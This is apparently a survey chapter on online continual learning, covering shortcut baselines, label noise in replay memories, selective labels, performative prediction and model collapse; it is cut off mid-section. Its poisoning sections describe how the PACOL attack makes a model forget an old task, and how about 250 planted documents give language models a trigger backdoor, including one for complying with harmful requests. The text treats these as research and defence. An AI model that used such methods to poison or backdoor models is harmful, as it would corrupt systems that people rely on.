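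In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the images. On the landmark photos, which have 10,788 classes, it was right 50% of the time by repeating the last label. On CLOC, it reached 17% by choosing the most common of the last ten labels. Plain replay had reached 20.3% on CLOC in the experiments of Ghunaim and colleagues. The two CLOC figures are not fully comparable, because Ghunaim's test scored batches of 128 photos, which makes copying harder. But they suggest that a good deal of a high score on CLOC may come from copying neighbouring labels.

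The researchers then built a model to exploit the weakness by taking a network pretrained on a billion Instagram photos and training only its last layer, always on the most recent data. The model's online accuracy was 82% on the landmarks and 27% on CLOC, well ahead of most published methods. At the end of the stream, it scored 5% and 1% on test photos from the whole period. Training the full network with uniform replay gave an online accuracy of only 34% and 14%.

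They instead test the model on photos that arrive a little later, and call the score near-future accuracy. The gap must be long enough to break up the runs but short enough that the world has hardly changed. They chose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier did no better than guessing, which was 256 photos for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC, or only 0.04% of the CLOC stream. On the landmarks, models trained only on recent photos scored about 70 points lower than before, while those with uniform replay scored about the same and took the lead. Models whose replay batches were half recent and half random photos did as well on near-future landmarks as those with fully random batches, but retained less.

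Under the new score, adaptation and memory conflict less than is usually assumed. When the learner could make five to ten updates per batch, the best method was replay with a last layer that compares vectors by direction instead of size. It reached 38% on the landmarks and 16% on CLOC, and still retained old landmarks well, at 77%. With one update per batch, a nearest-neighbour search over features from a frozen network did best on the landmarks, at 29%, with almost no training. These results fit covariate shift, where a landmark keeps its name when the weather or the camera changes, and would not carry over to a stream in which the names change.

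*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021), which introduced CLOC, reported that the best size for the replay memory changes during the stream and proposed a rule that adjusts it. Its protocol tests each model on photos from a different user than the ones it has just trained on, which removes some of the runs of repeated labels. Later work often dropped this safeguard. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), for example, tests on the next photo in the stream. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) also omits it and reports nearly double the best earlier accuracy on CLOC, but part of that gain may come from neighbouring photos sharing labels.

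Near-future accuracy can be too strict for some applications. If true labels arrive immediately and the stream consistently contains runs of the same label, repeating recent labels is useful to the people who rely on the model. But labels seldom arrive that fast, and in the label-delay experiments on CLOC the advantage faded quickly. A blind classifier takes almost no computation, so researchers can report its score beside the model's on any stream to show how much of the accuracy comes from copying recent labels.

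## Wrong labels and poisoned data in the stream

Old examples can become harmful as a stream changes, but some examples are harmful when they arrive. People and programs attach wrong labels, and sometimes someone plants data to damage the model. Such an example usually does little harm if the learner trains on it once and discards it, but if it enters the replay memory, the learner trains on it repeatedly.

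### Why storage magnifies errors

If a learner replays 10 examples per step from a memory of 200, each stored example has a 5% chance of replay at each step. An example that stays in memory for 500 steps is therefore used in about 25 updates.

If the memory is a random sample, replay concentrates wrong labels on a few photos without raising their share in training. With 20% wrong labels and ten new examples per step, 1,000 wrong labels arrive during the 500 steps, and the learner also replays wrong labels about 1,000 times. The arriving errors are on 1,000 different photos, but if the memory hardly changes during this time, the replayed errors are on the same 40, which a network can easily memorise. Random errors on many different photos largely cancel out, because they point to different wrong classes. Examples of old classes also come only from the memory, so no new correct labels arrive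 to outweigh the wrong ones.

Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, isolated this effect by keeping the labels in the stream correct and changing some only as the photos entered the memory. They used DER++, a version of DER that also trains on the stored labels, with a 500-slot memory on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

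| Wrong labels in memory | DER++, final accuracy (%) | DER++ with LiDER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| 1% | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| 10% | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| 25% | 28.7 | 30.8 |

The paper prints the three rates as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but these are almost certainly fractions, meaning 1%, 10% and 25%. At 0.25%, a memory of 500 examples would hold about one wrong label, which could hardly lower accuracy by eight points.

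LiDER, the researchers' own method, limits how sharply the network's output can change when the input changes slightly. This should keep the network from fitting its predictions too closely to individual stored photos. LiDER reduced the loss of accuracy when 10% of labels were wrong, but at 25% the network lost about 8.5 points with or without it.

### Rules that collect errors

A reservoir has about the same share of errors as the stream. If 5 of 10,000 arrivals have wrong labels, a memory of 100 examples holds an average of 0.05 mislabeled examples and has about a 5% chance of holding any.

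A class-balanced memory can hold a much larger share of errors. Suppose all five errors have the label "fox" and the stream contains no real foxes. In a 100-slot memory with ten classes, each class's equal share is ten slots, and the rule of Chrysakis and Moens keeps every example of a class that is below its share. All five errors stay and make up 5% of the memory instead of 0.05%. If the learner also replays the classes equally often, these five photos receive 10% of all replay.

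The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the rare class is real. Suppose the stream has 20 foxes among 10,000 photos, and 1% of the other photos get a random wrong label. About 11 of these mislabelled photos are labelled "fox", so 35% of the photos with that label are wrong, even though only 1% of the whole stream is mislabelled.

Rules that favour high loss or varied gradients also tend to select errors, so GSS assumes a stream without outliers. In *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination*, Hurtado, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2023) compared several rules using a memory of five photos per class. They trained for ten passes over each task and added no wrong labels.

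| Rule for filling the memory | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CORe50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 18.8 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| GSS | 20.1 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Reservoir | 22.9 | 15.6 | 24.8 |
| Closest to the class average | 24.7 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Outlier elimination | 24.7 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Only the most typical photos | 25.3 | 19.0 | 21.5 |

Outlier elimination finds each photo's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space and computes the share that have the same label as the photo. It drops photos whose share is below a threshold and fills the memory with a random sample of the rest. For example, a cat photo labelled "dog" has mostly cat photos as neighbours, so few of them share its label and it is dropped.

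In the last row, the rule keeps only the photos with the highest shares. This did about as well on CIFAR, but on CORe50 it did worse than a plain reservoir because the stored photos were nearly all alike. The threshold therefore matters, and the researchers chose it by trying several values. Highest-loss storage and GSS did worse than a reservoir on all three datasets even without added errors, so storing unusual examples seems to be a poor use of a very small memory.

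Rules for choosing what to replay have a similar weakness. MIR replays the stored examples whose loss would rise most after the next update, on the assumption that a rising loss means forgetting. Suppose the memory holds a cat photo labelled "dog", and the next update would raise the network's probability for "cat" from 60% to 80% and lower its probability for "dog" from 30% to 10%. The network would improve, but its loss on the stored label would rise by 1.10, so MIR would probably replay the photo and push the network back towards "dog".

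### Cleaning the memory

Errors in the memory also speed up forgetting. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, gave random wrong labels to between 0% and 60% of the examples in two streams and replayed from a reservoir. The more wrong labels there were, the faster the network lost its accuracy on the first task. Their method, Self-Purified Replay, cleans examples before storing them:

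1. Put arriving photos into a holding buffer as large as the memory.
2. When the buffer is full, train a network on its photos without using the labels. The network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photo and different features to different photos.
3. Take all the photos with the same label and compute how similar their features are. Give each photo a centrality score, which is high if the photo resembles others with high scores.
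4. Use the scores to estimate the probability that each label is correct, and admit photos to the memory with that probability. When the memory is full, evict the photos with the lowest probability.

Suppose four photos are labeled "cat". Three show cats and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another. The fourth shows a dog and has a similarity of 0.2 to each cat photo. If each cat photo's score is set to 1, the dog photo's score is 0.36. To make the estimates more reliable, the program repeats the calculation five times with randomly chosen links between photos and averages the results.

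The main network trains without labels too. Before a test, the program copies it and trains the copy on the labels in the memory, so a wrong label that gets past the filter never affects the main network. The table shows final accuracy in percent at three rates of random wrong labels. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Method | MNIST, 20% wrong | MNIST, 40% | MNIST, 60% | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% |
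|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir replay | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Reservoir replay with 1,000 trusted examples | 80.6 | 72.9 | 60.3 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Label-free training only | 81.5 | 69.2 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 |
| Filter only | 80.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Self-Purified Replay | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

Accuracy hardly falls as label errors increase because the filter removes most of them. On MNIST it removed 93% to 97% of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 it removed 76% at the lowest error rate and 54% at the highest, so at least a quarter of the labels in memory were still wrong. The method also stores twice as many photos as its memory size suggests, and the reservoir it was compared with could have used that extra storage too.

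On WebVision, a collection of web photos with real labelling errors, the filter lowered the accuracy of label-free training from 48.0% to 40.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" have no typical appearance, so the largest cluster of photos isn't necessarily the correct one. This is the study's only test with natural errors, and it suggests that results with randomly changed labels overstate how well filters work in practice.

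Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, correct MIR's weakness by comparing each stored example with its neighbours. Their method, SPHERE, computes how much the next update would raise the loss on example $i$, as MIR does, and then averages this change $\delta_i$ with the changes of similar examples:

$$\tilde\delta_i = \frac{\delta_i + n_i a_i}{1 + n_i}$$

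Here $a_i$ is the average change among the neighbours and $n_i$ is their total weight, which is larger when there are many close neighbours. For example, the loss of the cat labelled "dog" rises by 1.10. If correctly labelled cats with a total weight of 4 surround it, and their loss falls by 0.29 because the network has become better at recognising cats, the average is just below zero and the mislabelled cat gets no extra replay. If the loss of a whole group of photos rises by 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 and the group gets more replay. A further step discourages moving replay towards distant examples, and the program then mixes the result with uniform replay.

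The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 memory slots. Standard deviations range from 0.5 to 3.4 points.

| Method | No wrong labels (%) | 20% wrong (%) | 40% wrong (%) | 60% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 19.6 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Replay in proportion to the rise in loss, as in MIR | 19.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Plain replay with SPHERE | 20.9 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
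| GDumb, which trains only on the memory | 25.2 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| PuriDivER | – | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| PuriDivER with SPHERE | – | 39.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

SPHERE helps more as label errors increase, but most of the difference in the table comes from PuriDivER, an earlier method that estimates how reliable each stored label is and trains differently on reliable and doubtful examples. PuriDivER also spends extra computation on training from memory, but so does GDumb, which does no cleaning and is far less accurate. Choosing which stored labels to trust therefore seems to matter much more than choosing how often to replay each example. When all the labels were correct, adding SPHERE to the ACE loss lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 18.7%, though that gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

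In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to write programs and got a reward whenever a program passed one visible test. A wrong program can pass one test, so some rewards are errors, much like wrong labels. After four stages of training, the model solved 49.1% of the problems with SPHERE, 44.5% with MIR and 42.8% with uniform replay, judged by a full set of tests. But when Sun and colleagues scrambled the information about which problems were neighbours, the model still solved 48.6%, so agreement between neighbours explains little of this gain.

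### New or wrong

Like reducible loss and the density weights in CARES, these filters can mistake the first examples of something new for errors. If the three cats in the cat example were stand-alone cameras and the dog were the stream's first phone, correctly labelled "camera", the phone would also score 0.36, provided the similarities were the same. Outlier elimination would also drop the phone if it looked more like the stream's pocket calculators than its cameras, because too few of its nearest neighbours would be labelled "camera".

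Wrong labels are harder to tell apart from new kinds of data when the errors are far more common. Suppose 2% of arrivals have wrong labels, 0.1% belong to a new kind, and both look equally odd. Then 20 of every 21 odd examples are errors. Storing all of them would fill the learner's memory mostly with errors, but rejecting all of them would prevent it from learning the new kind.

Repetition can help separate wrong labels from examples of a new kind, because random errors scatter across classes while examples of a new kind resemble one another. A filter can only use this if it holds several of them at once, so the size of the holding buffer limits how rare a new kind can be. In a buffer of 500, a kind that makes up 1% of the stream appears about five times. A kind that makes up 0.1% usually appears once or not at all, and the filter will probably discard it every time. Holding about five examples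 of it together would take a buffer of 5,000. SPHERE has the same limit, since it fully counts a rise in loss only if neighbours share it. InfoRS can accept even the first example, but only if no similar photos in its memory contradict the label.

Repetition doesn't help when the errors are systematic. If an annotator labels every fox "dog", the foxes form a tidy cluster with matching labels, just as a new kind of dog would. Attackers can also plant data with systematic errors. Sun and colleagues' theory doesn't rule out such cases, since averaging over neighbours removes only errors that are independent of one another.

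Selecting the data farthest from known examples can also pick the wrong data. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) built a malware detector that selects programs for security analysts to label. They first selected the programs farthest from those already labelled, expecting to find new malware, but most were harmless, because harmless software is more common and also changes over time. Training on them biased the detector towards classifying programs as harmless, and selecting the closest programs worked better.

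Asking people to review odd-looking examples settles most individual cases but uses up the label budget. Amalapuram and colleagues cite an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 programs a day. If 2.1% of incoming programs look odd, one analyst can keep up with a stream of about 3,800 programs a day.

### Poisoning an old task

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) studies an attacker who wants a model to forget one earlier task and can add a few examples to the data for later tasks. The simplest attack adds mislabelled examples of the old task. The paper's own attack makes small changes to the pixels of new-task examples and keeps their labels correct. The attacker deliberately causes gradient interference by choosing changes that make training on these images move the weights in roughly the same direction as training on mislabelled old examples would.

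The attacks targeted learners that keep no real examples. Some of these learners penalise changes to important weights, and one replays images from a generative model. The table shows the results for the replay learner on five tasks, each of which involves telling two handwritten digits apart. The attacker added data only to tasks 4 and 5.

| Share of planted data | Accuracy on task 1, mislabelled examples (%) | Accuracy on task 1, PACOL (%) |
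|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| 1% | 22.9 | 71.9 |
| 3% | 8.9 | 68.0 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 65.7 |

PACOL does much less damage but is harder to detect. On a related dataset, the researchers tried four standard outlier filters with a budget of 5%, apparently the share of the data that a filter may discard. Applied to the raw images, the filters caught 19% to 98% of the mislabelled examples but only 7% to 18% of PACOL's. Discarding 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of each.

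These results probably overstate the danger for a learner with a replay memory, because replaying correct examples of task 1 would counteract the attack, though the study did not test this. On CIFAR-10 photos, PACOL lowered accuracy on the first task by only one to three points.

### 250 documents

Planted data can also give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They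 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

In two further experiments, the success of the attack again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, with the share of poisoned examples ranging from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the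 number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A low percentage of bad data does not show that a stream is safe. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant, the percentage needed shrinks as the stream grows, and the attacker has more places to plant them.

A reservoir is unlikely to magnify such an attack. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens are 260 million documents, and a reservoir of a million documents would hold about one of the 250 poisoned ones. A memory filled by score could hold many more if the attacker wrote documents that score highly. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Replaying stored poisoned documents would presumably slow this weakening, but they did not test replay.

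The study covered only two pretraining backdoors, both simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may require more documents. The researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A crude perplexity filter would probably catch the gibberish documents, because their perplexity is extremely high, but it would have much more trouble with a backdoor written in fluent text.

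### Defences and what they cost

The defence that needs the fewest resources is to record each example's source, arrival time and label history. At 32 bytes per example, records for 30 million documents take up about a gigabyte. If someone later finds that a source is bad, the learner can remove everything from it at once instead of judging each example separately. In the memory of 200 described above, removing a wrong label after 100 steps limits it to about five replays instead of 25. Records also let the learner cap how much of the memory one source can fill, though an attacker can publish under many names. Reputable sources can be poisoned too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

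Another defence is to wait before storing an example. Amalapuram and colleagues do this because many malware labels come from services that combine the verdicts of several antivirus programs, and these verdicts can take weeks or months to settle. Their detector adds a program to the replay memory only after 1, 3 or 11 months and then trains on it with the updated label. They report that the delay makes learning more stable. The delay helps only if somebody corrects the labels in the meantime, and replay does not protect the newest knowledge. With an 11-month delay, the detector could forget a malware family before any example of it reached the memory.

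A learner can also keep an example only when two versions of a model agree about its label. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to name the relation between two people or things in a sentence. A separate model, the purifier, scores the possible labels, and an example passes if its given label scores highest. A newer version of the purifier later repeats the check. Examples that pass both times go into a clean memory, and those that fail both times go into a second memory, where the learner uses them without their labels. The learner discards examples that pass only once.

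With 20% random wrong labels on the Tacred dataset, the full method reached 82.7% accuracy, against 74.3% for the best competing method. With 40%, it reached 79.6%, while none of the other methods compared exceeded 61%. The paper calls the purifier indispensable, but removing it at 20% wrong labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, although forgetting rose from 1.7 to 6.8 points. Removing either of the other two parts lowered accuracy even less, so the source of most of the gain is unclear. Both versions of the purifier also learn from the same stream, so they would probably make the same mistakes if labels were systematically wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle biased or adversarial feedback.

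Trusted examples, whose labels people have checked, can serve as training data or as a test. In the Self-Purified Replay experiments, 1,000 of them raised the accuracy of reservoir replay by 22 points on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, but did not help on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels. A set of 1,000 examples is also large for a learner whose memory had 300 or 500 slots.

A trusted set used to test each update before it goes live has to measure each old task separately. In the digit experiment, 1% of PACOL data lowered accuracy on task 1 by 15 points, but the average over all five tasks fell only from 93.6% to 91.0%. With 100 test items per task, the standard error at this accuracy is about 3.4 points, so the test can detect a 15-point drop but not a 3-point drop. The set also becomes outdated as the stream changes, and somebody has to replace it. It will not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored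 model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

A developer who discovers contamination after training can restore a model saved before the first bad example and retrain on the rest of the stream. A saved copy of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so weekly copies for a year need about 1.4 terabytes. Repeating all the training since that copy was saved is more expensive than storage, and is possible only if the developer has kept the stream. The developer also has to restore or clean the replay memory, or the learner will train on the same bad examples again.

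*ErrorEraser* (2025) describes a way to avoid this retraining. The method uses the data's distribution to estimate which examples are likely to have wrong labels, then erases what the model learned from them by adjusting its decisions around typical cases. Since it looks for wrong labels, it would probably miss planted examples like PACOL's, whose labels are correct.

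## Streams shaped by the model's own outputs and decisions

Wrong labels and planted examples come from people, but a deployed model can also distort its own stream. When a lender uses a model to approve loans, it can record repayments only for the loans the model approved. A chatbot's answers end up on web pages that later models train on.

### Loans that nobody made

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by granting the loan. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with this problem, including medical testing, hiring and content moderation.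 A larger memory or a better eviction rule doesn't solve it, because a rejected applicant never becomes a labelled example.

Suppose a lender earns 200 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 600 on each default, so it breaks even when 25% of borrowers default. It makes ten trial loans to self-employed people, and three default. The model estimates a default rate of 30% and rejects every later self-employed applicant. The true rate is 10%, and at that rate three or more of ten loans default about 7% of the time. Because the lender makes no more loans to this group, it gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate, which stays at 30%. If 200 self-employed people apply each month, the lender gives up about 24,000 dollars a month in expected profit.

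If the trial loans had instead made a risky group look safe, the lender would have kept lending to it, and the defaults would have raised the estimated risk, correcting the mistake. Most errors that last in such a stream are therefore overly cautious ones.

The lender can fix this by approving some rejected applicants at random. If it approves 5% of them, ten self-employed people get loans in the first month. The lender then has 20 loans with about four defaults, so it estimates a default rate of 20% and can start lending to the group again. If the group's true default rate had been 40%, the random loans would have cost about 1,200 dollars a month, much less than the 24,000. To estimate the default rate of all applicants, the lender has to give each random approval a weight of 20, one over its probability, as in active learning.

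Weighting can't repair the LendingClub records. The minimum credit score in 2012 was 660, and none of the 180,903 applications with lower scores or the 23,097 with no usable score received a loan. A model can extrapolate to these applicants from borrowers with higher scores, but the data contain no outcomes that could confirm its predictions. Missing outcomes also distort tests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research that found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy on everyone who applies. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies deliberate exploration to résumé screening, because a firm learns how good candidates are only by interviewing them.

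### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it concerns. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom its model considers risky. The higher rate makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it causes:

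$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The usual response to changing data is to retrain on data collected while the last model was in use. In a version of the researchers' coin-flip example, the share of a group of borrowers who default is $0.70 + 0.25\,(p - 0.50)$, where $p$ is the model's prediction. The first model predicts 50%, and 70% default. The retrained model predicts 70%, so interest rates go up and 75% default. The next one predicts 75%, and 76.3% default. The predictions settle at 76.7%, where they match the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would return the same model. Until then, a drift detector could report concept drift, although only the bank's own model had changed.

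A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. If the bank predicted 90%, then 80% would default. The forecast would be too high, but its squared error would be lower than at the stable point (0.170 against 0.179), because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. The lowest performative risk here comes from pushing more customers into default, so a bank that cares about its borrowers should not use this measure as its only goal.

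Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge, and neural networks generally don't have convex losses. Under conditions similar to those in the proof, stable points lie close to the points of lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the point of *highest* performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed model.

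*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting performative drift in data streams. A bank could also test for it by randomly assigning borrowers to two different models. Ordinary drift would affect both groups alike, while performative drift would differ between them.

### Training on the previous model's output

A generative model affects later data more directly, because other models can train on its output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied generations of models that each train on the previous one's output. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data, a decline they call model collapse.

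Collapse can happen even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. Suppose each model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous model, and 0.1% of that model's documents are about a given topic. The chance that the sample contains no documents on the topic is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If that happens, every later model gives the topic a probability of zero. The remaining topics disappear by chance in the same way until only one is left.

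Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for normal distributions. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate is correct on average. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends to zero. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves about every 69 generations.

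They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a continuation for every 64-token block of that text, and they trained the next generation on the continuations. Given a passage about church towers, the first model generated text about Revival architecture, while the fifth-generation model described something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

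Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. The reported drop in performance from training on generated text is "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means a rise of 20 to 28 points, perplexity reached at most 62, so the later models still learned much of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

### Replacing data or adding to it

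In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when the output is added to the earlier data instead. They solved this case for a linear model with $d$ weights. The first generation trains on $T$ real examples, and each later one adds $T$ more, with labels from the latest model plus random noise. Let $\hat w_n$ be the weights after generation $n$, and let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in that generation's labels would cause if the model trained on them alone.

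If the new data replaces the old, the next model copies its predecessor and adds a fresh error, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. If the data accumulates, the new block is only $1/n$ of the training set, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n/n$. Squaring and adding up the independent errors gives the expected squared error in the two cases:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

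Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first error grows without limit, and the second never exceeds 1.64 times the error of the first model. In an intermediate case, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows with each generation. The error then grows like the logarithm of $n$. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's, with a last column for a learner that had collected real data all along:

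| Generation | Replace | Replace, with more output each time | Accumulate | Same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | about 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting with a new network at each generation. The loss on test stories rose when model output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Replacing the data with more output each time slowed the rise in loss but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when human writing is lost. A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved much like the language models.

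For face images, accumulation only slowed the decline. The generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost rarer details such as glasses.

### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Much of the later argument depends on which comparison a researcher chooses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of real data would give. By that standard, the accumulating learner in the table also collapses, with an error of 1.55 after ten generations, compared with 0.1 for real data. Its first model is its best, so the extra data never helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

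*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that critics ignore how long collapse takes. In the simple model with topics, the expected number of generations until only one topic is left is proportional to the number of examples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. This number is enormous for web-sized datasets, so the paper argues that there is virtually no present threat of total collapse. However, the time to total collapse is a poor guide to how soon rare topics vanish. A topic that appears about once in the sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, whether the sample has a thousand documents or a billion.

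The other main remedy in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) is fresh real data. The linear model gives a rough idea of how much is enough. If a share $p$ of each generation's data is real and the rest comes from the previous model, the error levels off at about $1/(1-(1-p)^2)$ times the first model's. That is about 1.3 times with 50% real data and 5.3 times with 10%.

Researchers still disagree about training on purely synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on such data, while *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that simple networks can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset that they generate themselves. Replay from a frozen copy of the model also uses model output, but to preserve old abilities while the model learns from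 real new data.

### AI-written text on the web

Web crawls now contain a lot of model output. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 22.9% to 24.4% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share is growing faster each year. The share among new pages is probably higher, since this estimate covers both old and new pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 900,000 pages by Ahrefs, a search-marketing tools company. The study's title gives the share among new pages as 74%, which counts any page with some AI content.

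Counting the pages that a detector flags gives the wrong answer, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. The uncorrected count shows a substantial share of AI text even for the years before commercial language models existed. If a detector catches a share $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If it flags 22.8% of a crawl, the true share of AI pages is 23.6%. The estimate for 2026 comes from a more elaborate statistical model that also corrects for detector errors.

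The correction works for measuring the share of AI text, but removing that text requires classifying each page correctly. After filtering with the same hypothetical detector, a crawl would still be about 3% AI text. That may be too much, because *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. To reach 0.1%, the detector would have to catch 99.7% of AI pages. It's unclear how far the proof applies to real crawls, where people choose and edit much of the AI text they publish. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list this human filtering among the questions they left open.

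Old data offers some protection without a detector. Snapshots of the web from before late 2022 contain very little AI text, so a developer who replays them, as in the experiment with eleven years of web pages, keeps mostly human writing in the training data. The developer still needs new human text to cover later events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes anchoring training data in human text as the standard remedy. It adds that relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes a model more fragile.

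### Learning from games and attacks

Some systems train on their own activity on purpose. The danger of collapse is smaller if something outside the model judges the results. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, let models play two small puzzle games without knowing the rules. In one, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes. In the other, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game describes what happened in words. The method, OEL, then turns the records of play into training data:

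1. The model reads 15 to 50 games one after another and writes notes on the likely rules and good strategies. The program cuts the notes off at a fixed length, and in one version it discards any entry that isn't in the required format.
2. The program takes situations from other games. For each one, the model answers without the notes.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads the same situation with the notes. Training moves the first model's word probabilities towards those of the copy, so that the model no longer needs the notes.
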